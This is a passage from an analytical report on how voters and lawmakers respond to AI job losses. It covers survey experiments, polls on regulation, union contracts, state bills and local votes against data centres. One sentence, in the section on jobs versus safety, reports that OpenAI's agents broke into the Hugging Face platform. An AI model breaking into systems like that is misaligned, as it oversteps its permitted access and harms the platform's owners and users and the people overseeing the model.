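**The companies behind AI are well known.** Few voters could name a company that makes industrial robots, while the leading AI companies and their chief executives are constantly in the news. If voters turned on foreigners partly because machines gave them nobody to blame, they might now blame these companies. The Luddites also sent threatening letters to hosiers and manufacturers by name. But the AI companies are American, and Chaudoin and Mangini's argument implies that nationalist voters would hesitate to weaken them. Many people also use and like their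 products.

**AI affects educated workers.** Robots mainly displaced workers without a degree, especially men. AI can do much of the work of lawyers, analysts and software developers, who vote more often than average and have professional bodies to lobby for them. In the British study, educated workers gained from new technology and supported the government more. If AI starts to hurt them, governments could lose some of that support. But many of these workers also have savings and skills that help them move to other jobs, so they may be less angry than their exposure suggests. The clerks whose work most clearly has capped demand have less political influence.

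**Executives of leading AI companies have said publicly that their products could eliminate many jobs.** This makes the cause of job losses harder to miss than it was with robots, and opponents can quote the companies. Zhang's results give reason to doubt that this will strengthen a backlash, since clear evidence about automation did not change what people wanted. But Zhang's participants read about a general trend in a survey, while someone who loses a job to AI may already know which product replaced them and what its maker predicted.

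## Whom do voters blame for AI job losses, and what do they ask for?

Most voters want governments to regulate AI and retrain workers, and American Republicans want limits on immigration even more than retraining. Few people yet choose a candidate because of AI. Researchers seldom ask people directly whom they blame for lost jobs. They usually show people invented stories that give different causes for the losses, and compare what each group wants politicians to do.

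### AI compared with offshoring

Voters seem to react more harshly when jobs move abroad than when they are automated. Leonardo Baccini, Costin Ciobanu and Krzysztof Pelc described layoffs of 1,000 people to 3,500 Americans and gave the cause as offshoring, automation or bankruptcy. According to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026), participants expected politicians to step in after offshoring or automation, but less so after a bankruptcy. Only offshoring increased demand for leaders who would use force or ignore the rules.

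Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, compared attitudes toward offshoring and generative AI. They wrote 81 scenarios in which one or the other changed prices and jobs. In one scenario, AI halves the price of smartphones, cuts factory jobs by 25 percent and increases data science jobs by 25 percent. About 6,000 Americans and Canadians each read four randomly chosen scenarios, either all about offshoring or all about AI, so a difference between the two groups' answers shows how people feel about the cause itself.

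People preferred AI to offshoring, Democrats most strongly. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (2024), the researchers' summary for general readers, adds that support for AI fell when it came with job losses. Democrats stayed fairly positive even then, while Republicans became more sceptical.

Voters thus started out viewing AI more favorably than foreign competition, which fits the earlier evidence that they turned on imports and immigrants sooner than on robots. But this survey dates from November 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that helped write emails.

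### What makes job losses acceptable

Price changes affected people's answers at least as much as job changes did. The same research group had found this for workplace computers, and the pattern should help firms that use AI to sell things more cheaply. People are willing to accept some job losses in return for lower prices, but most doubt that AI will bring them. On average, participants in the November 2023 survey thought AI would raise company profits and improve products, but not make them cheaper.

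Demand for strict AI rules depends on profits as well as jobs. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in eleven countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland and South Korea. The survey asked how strictly governments should regulate AI at work, and varied what happened to jobs and profits. Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit. It fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

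People seem most opposed to job losses that benefit no one. This suggests that resentment of rich companies is not the main motive. If it were, demand for strict rules should be highest when firms profit from the layoffs. Where demand is capped, AI creates little new work and people often don't notice the savings, so they may react as if nobody had gained.

In the same survey, support for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI ranged from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain. Left-leaning people wanted stricter rules than right-leaning people, but the fate of jobs changed answers across the political spectrum, as much among supporters of the radical right as among anyone else.

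### Four views of what AI does

People's demands depend partly on how they think AI affects the economy. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) studies these beliefs using the November 2023 survey, in which the polling company YouGov questioned 3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians online. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT, read about a company that adopted generative AI, and answered eight questions on what would happen to its profits, sales, prices, product quality and workers. Borwein and colleagues then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group people with similar patterns of answers.

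| Group | Share | What its members expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies gain, but workers lose jobs and pay, and customers get worse products at higher prices |
| Complementers | 33.5% | Workers become more skilled and products improve, though prices may rise and hiring may fall |
| Uncertains | 17% | They do not know |
| Skeptics | 12% | Little change |

Substituters, who see AI as a replacement for workers, were more likely to be women, middle-aged, white and rural, while complementers were more likely to be men, younger, university-educated, Black and urban. Most clerical workers are women, so substituters may overlap with people whose jobs face capped demand, but the paper does not compare the groups by occupation.

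Participants next chose up to three policies from a list of ten. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose regulating AI, taxing AI and automation, and reducing immigration, and less likely to choose education and retraining. Borwein and colleagues conclude that people who see AI as a threat favour policies that delay job losses over those that help workers adapt.

That conclusion compares groups and does not describe what Substituters want most. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular choices overall, and Substituters still backed retraining. The conclusion also depends on counting regulation as a way to delay job losses, but someone who chose "regulating AI" might have been thinking about privacy or false information. Complementers were more likely than Substituters to want limits on trade, which doesn't fit the pattern.

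### What people ask for

The researchers also asked people to rate policies from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support). In *The Coming AI Backlash* (2025), a Foreign Affairs essay, they report that retraining averaged about 4, followed by regulation and then more social spending. Immigration limits averaged 3.4 and trade limits 3.2.

In the essay's figures, Republicans rated immigration limits 4.0, higher than any other policy, and trade limits (3.5) about as highly as retraining. This contradicts the essay's claim that people ranked retraining first whatever their party, which Northeastern University's news story about the study, *Americans and Canadians agree*, repeats. Limits on immigration would not stop a company from replacing its call-centre staff with software, and might even encourage it to, since scarcer workers cost more.

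Some politicians could go further and present AI as a replacement for immigrants. The Parti Québécois, which supports Quebec's independence from Canada, has proposed using automation and robots instead of immigrant labour. A party that did this could support AI and still appeal to people worried about their jobs.

Money alone may not satisfy people who lose their jobs to AI. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and sorted workers by what they value most about their job. A third valued the work itself, 26 percent the pay and benefits, 23 percent the company of others, and 17 percent the status. The proportions were similar for high and low earners.

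Jacobs then asked how large a guaranteed income people would need to leave their job. The typical worker who cared mostly about pay would leave for 70 percent of their salary, compared with 80 percent for someone who valued the work itself. A fifth of workers would stay even if offered 120 percent of their salary.

Overall, workers who cared mostly about pay were the most pessimistic about AI's political effects and the most supportive of redistribution. But when workers expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose more among those attached to work for other reasons. Jacobs suggests this helps explain why welfare payments have not stopped people hurt by technology from turning to populist parties.

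The survey measured expectations only once, so it can't show whether fear of AI makes people distrust politics or distrustful people are quicker to fear AI. Jacobs works partly for Google DeepMind, which also supported the survey. The finding is still a reason to doubt that compensation would calm a backlash as well as it seems to have done when Trade Adjustment Assistance reached laid-off factory workers, because a former office clerk on a full basic income would still have lost a workplace and a role.

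### The party split has probably changed

In the November 2023 survey, American Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020 and less likely to have voted for Joe Biden. In Canada, they leaned towards the left-wing New Democratic Party, which has close ties to unions. Worried workers can therefore support the right in one country and the left in another, depending on which party already represents people like them.

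Borwein and colleagues warn that these ties may not last, because the Trump administration has since allied itself with the large AI companies. Newer polls suggest that American opinion has shifted. In 2023, Democrats were more relaxed than Republicans about AI, even when it cost jobs. But in a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 percent of all adults thought it was developing too slowly.

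The two surveys asked different questions, and a person can believe that AI makes workers more skilled and still want it to slow down. But the change would make sense if people follow their party's leaders. If they do, beliefs from 2023 are a poor guide to how the parties will divide in 2028.

Party may also matter less than these figures suggest. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told the pollsters that protecting workers should be a high priority. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), finds that workers' age and party do little to predict whether they see AI as a threat to jobs. In the September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

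### Jobs or safety?

In November 2023, Americans and Canadians ranked losing jobs to AI above every other worry about the technology, including its military use. By September 2026, worry about losing control of AI had caught up. About eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

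Between the two surveys, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and by September executives of leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace. The surveys again used different questions, so part of the change may come from the wording.

Likely voters in Iowa and Ohio strongly supported AI safety rules in a poll just before the November election. The Republican pollster Rob Schmidt's firm asked about 500 of them in each state about ten proposals. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that every proposal won at least 73 percent support in both states. Government testing of models before release drew 85 percent in Iowa and 87 percent in Ohio. In both states, 67 percent wanted reasonable safety rules even if the United States would not always lead the global AI race. The memo does not identify who paid for the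 poll, and none of the six proposals that Stanciuc describes is about jobs.

People in other countries also put safety first. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of invented regulations that differed in three ways:

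- whether the aim was safety or innovation
- whether governments or technology firms were in charge
- whether the rules were national or international

The regulation's aim affected choices most. People chose a regulation that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than one that put innovation first, or roughly 56 percent of the time against 44. The other two features each shifted choices by about 3 points. The preference for safety held in six of the seven countries, but in China it was too weak to be sure of.

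Participants judged regulations for workplaces, policing and war separately. They preferred safety about equally in all three, but for workplaces they had no clear preference between government control and control by the firms themselves. A backlash over job losses may therefore not produce strict public regulation of employers. It is also unclear what participants meant by "safety" at work. Some may have been thinking of job security, and others of surveillance or dangerous mistakes by AI.

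Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference in support for regulation between occupational groups. They take this to mean that worry about jobs is widespread and no stronger in the most threatened groups. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry about AI was job loss, because he could picture driverless trucks running day and night on the interstate. His answer fits Lundgren and Tallberg's interpretation, since exposure scores rate his job as fairly safe.

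People who want to protect jobs don't necessarily want safety rules. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* found that people in Germany and Spain who expected AI to displace more jobs over the next ten years were slightly less supportive of strict safety oversight, though the effect was only marginally significant in Spain. The researchers suggest that these people may expect safety rules to make AI trustworthy enough for companies to adopt it faster. If so, someone mainly concerned with keeping their job could reasonably prefer a ban or a tax to a safety test.

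Together, the polls show that most people want both kinds of rule. They rarely show which one people would give up, because respondents can say yes to both.

### Strong opinions, few votes

AI mattered little to most voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI ranked last among the factors that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Other polls also rank AI low, but their figures differ because they asked different questions. The AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 midterm voters let people rate many issues as "crucial". About a quarter gave AI that rating (Boak (2026), in *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt*), and about half gave it to high prices.

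| Poll | What it measured | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, November 2026 | What drove people's votes | 1%, last |
| AP Voter Poll, October–November 2026 | Share calling AI a "crucial" factor | About 25% |
| Poll of 1,502 registered voters, September 2026 | Which of 13 issues people care about | Last |

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports the September poll. The poll was sponsored by an organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose campaign for Congress the AI industry had opposed. The sponsor had an interest in showing that voters care about AI, which makes AI's last place more believable. Half of the same voters said AI was moving too fast. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, notes that Gallup's tracking poll of what Americans see as the country's most important problems did not list AI in mid-2026.

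Voters still wanted action on AI. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after their victory, respondents named AI companies and data centres along with health insurers and drug companies. About six in ten people in the AP Voter Poll said AI would hurt society more than help it. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

These results are compatible, since a voter may want tough rules on AI companies and still choose a candidate because of the price of food. Politicians therefore gain few votes by regulating AI, but they would also lose few. The industry's campaign spending could then matter more than public opinion, because the companies care about the details of a law and most voters do not.

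Some of the anger also has no clear target. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing AI had done. Younger union members in Michigan told him they feared for careers they were just beginning. On the same panel, Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said AI executives' own warnings about job losses had added to public anxiety. Both accounts are impressions, not measurements, but they support the idea that AI companies have made themselves easier to blame than robot makers were.

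### Could a campaign turn opinion into action?

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether political messages could mobilise people, using a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read one of three invented political statements about automation and AI, and a control group read none. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for the technology. The pessimistic one predicted worse work and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two.

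In the control group, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced one by 4. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points. People who read the pessimistic statement were 12 points more likely to give job losses as a reason for acting.

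The messages had a weaker effect on what people did. Participants could choose one of three petitions and follow a link to sign it on Change.org. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement lowered the share of people willing to sign any petition by about 3 percentage points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which would explain why parties have avoided the subject. This may not apply to a party that campaigns against AI, because it would use the pessimistic message.

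About 43 percent of participants said they would sign, and about 3 percent did, although signing took only a few clicks. Signing publicly on a website takes more commitment than ticking a box in a survey, so the 3 percent may understate support for a law. The researchers calculate that the same rate across the American population would still produce 6.8 million signatures. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition and 36 percent the pessimistic one.

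### What surveys can't show about people still in work

Almost everyone in these studies was imagining their own or someone else's job loss. Surveys can measure which policies people accept and, by randomly varying the details of a layoff, which details change their minds. They are much weaker at predicting what someone will do after losing a job.

Ordinary polls include too few people who have lost a job to AI to study them separately. Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 AI-related layoffs since May 2023, about 0.13 percent of American jobs. At that rate, a poll of 2,000 workers would include two or three people who had been laid off. The count may be too low, but even ten times as many would be too few.

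Researchers also tell participants in experiments what caused the layoffs, which people often can't determine in real life. Experiments can therefore show how people would react if they were sure AI was responsible, but not how many will become sure.

Direct contact with AI can change people's opinions of it, but the direction is unclear. According to EIG, workers who don't use AI are 31 percentage points more likely to call it a threat to jobs than those who do. This may be because people learn AI's limits by using it, or because people who fear AI avoid it. Losing a job to AI may also affect opinions differently from using it at work.

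Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and co-authors that comes closer to a personal threat by showing workers a video of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. This suggests that a threat to people's own jobs affects their demands to restrict the technology more than their demands for compensation, though the participants still had their jobs when they answered.

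Most of the detailed evidence is also old. Three journal articles and the Foreign Affairs essay all draw on the November 2023 survey (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*), so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A project funded by the Russell Sage Foundation will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, because no existing data set tracks how such beliefs change. At Goldman's rate, all four waves together would include only about ten people who had lost a job to AI.

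A better test would copy Margalit's study of trade and the presidential vote. Researchers could compare the votes of places or people hit by layoffs that employers attributed to AI with the votes of those hit by other layoffs. This would avoid relying on opinions, which were a poor guide to the political effects of Chinese imports.

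## How does fear of AI job losses become law?

Fear of AI job losses has become law mostly where a small, organised occupation defended its own work, as therapists did in Illinois. Bookkeeping clerks and customer service representatives are far more numerous, but lawmakers have done little for them beyond introducing bills in Congress. Voters have gone much further against data centres, siding against development in 40 of 41 local measures on 3 November 2026, though concerns about electricity, water and quality of life explain those votes better than concerns about jobs do.

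### Who can turn a loss into a law

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones in politics. Suppose software would replace 1,000 court reporters, each earning $80,000 a year, in a state of 20 million people. If the courts passed on the whole saving, each resident would gain $4 a year and each reporter would lose $80,000. The reporters would have a strong reason to pay dues and hire a lobbyist, while hardly any residents would notice the issue.

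A customer service representative has as much to lose as a court reporter earning the same pay. But the 2.6 million customer service representatives work for thousands of employers, and most have no association to join. A law protecting them would also protect those who did nothing to get it, so each can reasonably leave the campaigning to others.

Unorganised workers can still have influence if they live close together, because legislators represent places. House members whose districts suffered most from Chinese imports voted for more trade protection. Clerical workers are spread too evenly to have the same effect. The average House district has about 9,400 customer service representatives, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers. If AI eliminated half of those jobs, the 4,700 people affected would be equal to about 2 percent of the roughly 250,000 who vote in a typical midterm House race.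 That could decide a close race, but most members could ignore it.

Licensed professions have an advantage in getting laws that keep AI out of their work. State law already defines who may do the work, a board enforces that definition, and a professional association watches for changes. A short amendment may be enough to exclude AI, and the profession can present it as protection for patients or clients. Digital Planet notes that licensing shields some jobs, such as radiologists', regardless of what AI can do.

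Unions can bargain with employers directly, but they cover few of the workers at risk. Brookings put union participation in the US private sector at 6 percent in 2023. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, attributes Washington's hesitant response partly to low union participation, technology companies' political donations, and AI job losses being more spread out than factory closures were.

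San Jose and Seattle have high concentrations of well-paid software developers, but both cities elect Democrats by wide margins, so neither party gains a House seat by courting those developers. On trade, members from safe seats shifted only about half as far as members from competitive ones. Developers can donate to campaigns, but most have no union or licence, and some work for the companies that build AI.

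### Laws and bills aimed at jobs

The table lists the main American examples. The laws protect nurses, therapists, court reporters and state employees, all of whom had a licence, a union or a professional association before AI became a threat.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Employers state whether automation or AI contributed to a mass layoff | In use since March 2025 |
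| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Senators Warner and Hawley) | Large employers report AI's effects on their staffing to the Labor Department | Introduced November 2025 |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act (Senators Gallego and Justice) | Callers can ask for a person in the United States; penalties for moving call centres abroad | Introduced July 2025 |
| California driver requirement | A trained person must be aboard heavy autonomous trucks | Vetoed 2023 and 2024 |
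| Oregon nursing title law | Only a human may use the title "nurse" | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois therapy law | AI may not provide therapy | In force since August 2025 |
| California limits on court recording | Courts need a human reporter in most civil and family hearings | In force, with local exceptions since 2024 |
| New York LOADinG Act | State agencies may not use automated systems to displace employees | Signed December 2024 |
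| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Senator Sanders) | A one-time tax on AI companies, paid into a public fund | Proposed June 2026 |

**Layoff disclosure.** The Warner-Hawley bill would require companies to report how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they left unfilled. The number of unfilled positions matters most, since firms have so far reduced young people's employment mainly by hiring less. The bill has support in both parties because it places no restrictions on companies. Digital Planet urged Congress in March 2026 to pass a bipartisan bill of this kind.

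New York's experience suggests that disclosure depends heavily on what employers choose to admit. The state added a box about automation to the form that employers file before a mass layoff, and no employer that filed in the first months ticked it. Yet employers nationwide have publicly blamed AI for many of their cuts. A company can look good by blaming AI in public, but may only invite questions by reporting it to a state labour department. The form also doesn't cover jobs that companies leave unfilled when workers leave.

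**Requirements for a human.** Truck drivers have pushed for laws requiring a person in the vehicle. California's legislature twice passed such a bill with the backing of the Teamsters union, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that existing regulators could oversee the trucks. The requirement would have applied only in California. Texas has allowed vehicles without a driver since 2017, and Aurora began driverless commercial runs there in 2025.

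The health laws vary in how much work they protect. Oregon's law protects only the title of nurse, so a hospital may still give a nurse's tasks to software that isn't called a nurse. The Illinois law protects the work therapists do. They may use AI for scheduling and notes, but AI may not talk to patients as a therapist or make treatment decisions, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. Supporters mainly cited patient safety, pointing to chatbots that had given dangerous advice.

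Richmond also expects mental health counselling jobs to grow with AI, because many people who want counselling cannot afford it. Illinois has therefore protected a job for which demand is probably elastic, while data entry, where demand is probably capped, has no such law. Legal protection has been more closely linked to workers' organisation and a plausible safety argument than to the risk of job loss.

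California's court rule protects reporters' jobs but harms litigants. It dates from long before generative AI and restricts electronic recording. As reporters retired and courts struggled to replace them, many hearings went ahead with no word-for-word record, which makes an appeal much harder. In 2024 the Los Angeles court began allowing recordings in some cases where no reporter was available and the party couldn't afford a private one.

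The call-centre bill is the closest thing to a law for workers in fields where demand is probably capped. One of its two sponsors, Ruben Gallego, represents Arizona, one of the states where customer service jobs are most concentrated. The bill also treats AI and foreign call centres as one problem, which makes political sense because voters react more strongly to offshoring. A right to a human agent could preserve some jobs, but only as many as are needed to serve callers who insist on a person.

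**Taxes, income support and public stakes.** These proposals are much larger and have been harder to pass. Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies' stock, arguing that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge and should enrich everyone. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres. According to Garekar, President Trump was preparing in June 2026 to discuss government equity stakes in AI companies with their leaders. Darrell West of Brookings told Garekar that the administration had cut federal programmes that retrain workers.

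A California vote suggests that taxing technology fortunes is harder than opposing data centers. Proposition 40 would have imposed a 5 percent tax on the wealth of people with more than $1 billion. Curi (2026) reported in *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* that the measure appeared headed for defeat the morning after the election. Technology executives funded the opposition, and Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed the measure. As in Olson's problem, such a tax gives a few rich people a strong reason to fight it and each ordinary voter a small, uncertain benefit.

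### What unions have won in contracts

The most detailed limits on AI that unions have won are in contracts, not statutes. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023. The agreement that followed barred studios from crediting AI as a writer and from treating its output as source material, which would have reduced a writer's pay. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, and they had to tell writers if any material they gave them was AI-generated. Writers could still choose to use AI with the company's consent.

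The same agreement set minimum numbers of writers for most television series. That clause may protect jobs more directly than the AI clauses, because a studio must hire the negotiated minimum even if its writers become twice as productive and it needs fewer of them. The agreement covered only studios that had signed it and ran until May 2026.

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, closed ports there for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract raises wages by 62 percent, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and guarantees jobs when employers add semi-automated machinery. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported the union's position on automation.

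Dockworkers on the West Coast had made the opposite choice in 1960. Their union let employers bring in machinery in return for a fund that paid for guaranteed earnings and early retirement. Organised workers can therefore refuse automation or accept it in exchange for compensation, but they need to be able to stop work to do either.

Few office workers can put as much pressure on an employer by striking as dockworkers can. A port strike holds up goods that no one else can unload, whereas a strike by bookkeeping clerks might persuade the employer to try AI software sooner. AI weakens the threat of a strike most in the jobs it can already do, so unions there will probably get less in each round of bargaining. They also need to win their protections before the employer has a working replacement.

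Some unions that represent office workers have made smaller gains. According to Garekar, the Communications Workers of America, whose members include call-centre staff, has won safeguards including openness about automated surveillance. Its journalists' section won an arbitration case that forced Politico's owner to shut down two AI tools in May 2026. The tools had produced reports full of errors with no editorial review. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, wants guarantees against layoffs and pay cuts caused by AI. It told reporters before the midterms that it was writing its own AI bill, according to Stanciuc.

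### The votes against data centres

Data centres are the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Unlike job losses, each data centre has a known site, and it usually needs a local council's approval. So even opponents who have never organised before know whom to pressure.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 41 local ballot measures from 3 November 2026, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Piqua, banned all data centres. One Wisconsin community will now require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

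The 40 to 1 result is a little weaker than it sounds. Several of the votes, in Illinois and New Jersey, were only advisory. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the 41 places are not a fair sample of the country. But polls elsewhere also found opposition, including an NBC News exit poll in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion site, residents also recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed it.

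The same exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, far more than the Cygnal and AP polls found for AI alone. The NBC figure covers both AI and data centres and includes two levels of importance, which makes the subject look more important. Data centres probably moved more votes than AI alone did.

The largest consequences may come from Texas. Curi cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the state accounts for 41 percent of the new American data-centre capacity due in 2028. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium on new data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Abbott, a Republican, had already told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits in September. Most political analysts do not expect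 Democrats to block construction permanently. Cameron quotes a J.P. Morgan strategist who says efforts to slow the buildout before the election had been temporary or had "struggled to advance".

### How far do jobs explain those votes?

Worry about jobs explains some of the general hostility to AI but little of the opposition to data centres. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports two surveys in which Pew asked Americans whether data centres are mostly good or mostly bad for various things.

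| Mostly bad for | August 2026 | January 2026 | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 54% | 39% | 15 |
| Home energy costs | 50% | 38% | 12 |
| Quality of life nearby | 49% | 30% | 19 |
| Local jobs | 24% | 15% | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 21% | 12% | 9 |

Fewer than a quarter of Americans thought data centres were bad for local jobs. The survey question was about work at or near the site, so it did not measure concern about office jobs lost to the AI that runs there.

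Jobs are the main argument for building data centres. When the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked people to explain their views, supporters most often mentioned jobs, community and the future, while opponents mentioned water, resources and the environment. The Verge Today (2026) reports that 55 percent of supporters in a Gallup survey gave job opportunities as their main reason, and that Maine's governor cited jobs when she vetoed an 18-month moratorium. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest labour organisation, includes the building trades, whose members gain from construction. Its president, Liz Shuler, said before the midterms that data centres "will be built".

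The measures and campaigns rest on the same local arguments. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centres to protect air, drinking water and public health, according to Spotlight PA (2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the November results to anger over utility bills and pollution, and to a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) adds an objection about public money. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax at a projected cost of about $3.3 billion, and an organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented this while their schools were closing.

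Researchers disagree about which local harm matters most. Stephen Ansolabehere, whose surveys also found that imports had little local effect on opinions about trade, told Harvard's Salata Institute that people ask less about what a data centre will cost than about "what it will feel like to live next to one". According to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*, the writer Andy Masley reviewed several polls and concluded that local environmental and economic harms drive opposition to data centres, and that beliefs about AI matter little.

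The essay *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues the opposite, that people object because they distrust AI, technology companies and big money, and complain about water afterwards. Two findings support this. Pew found that people who live near a data centre hold much the same views as everyone else, according to Fortune (2026), which would be odd if people objected only because of noise and bills. Masley notes that in one poll an "AI data center" was meaningfully less popular than a traditional one, though the two would affect their neighbours in similar ways.

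Caltech notes that politicians including Sanders and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, have spoken against data centres and their effect on jobs. Sanders published a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. A few months later, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centres.

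The geography of the opposition suggests that fear for jobs was not its main cause. According to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), two-thirds of planned data centres are in rural areas, where fewer people do the office work that AI threatens. If fear for jobs had driven the votes, opposition should have been strongest in places with many clerks and analysts, but it was strongest in small Ohio towns where a data centre had been proposed. I think fear of losing work made voters less willing to give AI companies the benefit of the doubt, but the polls do not measure how much that added to the opposition.

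A local ban also does little for a threatened worker, because the software that replaces a clerk in Piqua can run on computers in another state or country. Lawmakers can address complaints about power bills without restricting AI. Oregon requires data centres that use 20 megawatts or more to pay their own share of electricity costs, and Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that no other state did.

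### Do states at risk legislate more?

Digital Planet claims that the states with the most jobs at risk from AI legislate four times as much on AI as the safest states. But this count hardly measures whether legislators were responding to threatened workers, so it is not strong evidence that fear of job losses becomes law.

The appendix to the Digital Planet report lists three kinds of bill in the count: those that regulate how state agencies use AI, those that regulate automated decisions (especially about public benefits), and those that create a chief AI officer or similar post. None is about protecting workers in private companies. The main report also counts bills that legislators only proposed. The figures appear to come from the Beeck Center's *State-Level Digital Transformation Policy Scan*, a Georgetown University project that collects bills on how governments themselves use AI.

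The timing also doesn't fit a response to job losses, because Digital Planet's figures are projections for the next two to five years. Legislators might act on a forecast, but the District of Columbia, which has the highest projected loss at 11.3 percent of jobs, has no AI legislation. Digital Planet attributes the lack of legislation to the District being federally governed.

Other differences between the states could produce the same pattern:

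- **Wealth.** Massachusetts, Virginia, Maryland, Washington and Colorado are near the top for risk and have high incomes. Mississippi and Louisiana, near the bottom, are among the poorest states.
- **Party.** Democrats controlled both legislative chambers in all five of those high-risk states in 2025, and Republicans controlled both in Wyoming, Mississippi and Louisiana.
- **The technology industry.** The risk index rises with the number of software developers and analysts in a state, so it partly measures the size of the industry. A state with many AI companies and customers has more reason to write rules about AI, whatever happens to jobs.
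- **Time.** Wyoming's legislature meets for about 40 days one year and 20 the next. Massachusetts legislators sit for most of the year and will file a bill at a resident's request, which raises the number of proposals.

Party can't be the whole explanation, since Republican states legislate on AI too. Government Technology (2025) describes a Texas law on the government's use of AI and reports that only 12 states had passed no AI law. The number of state AI measures also depends on what researchers count. Government Technology reports 252 proposed in 2025, while the headline of an analysis by the think tank AEI puts the number above 1,000. That gap is as large as the one Digital Planet reports between risky and safe states.

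A better test would count only laws that restrict or discourage replacing workers, and compare states with similar incomes, party control and technology industries. CSMaP (2025), a research centre at New York University, already sorts state technology laws by the sponsor's party and by whether one party controls the state. But fifty states are probably too few to separate the effects of factors that overlap this much.

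### What legislators talk about

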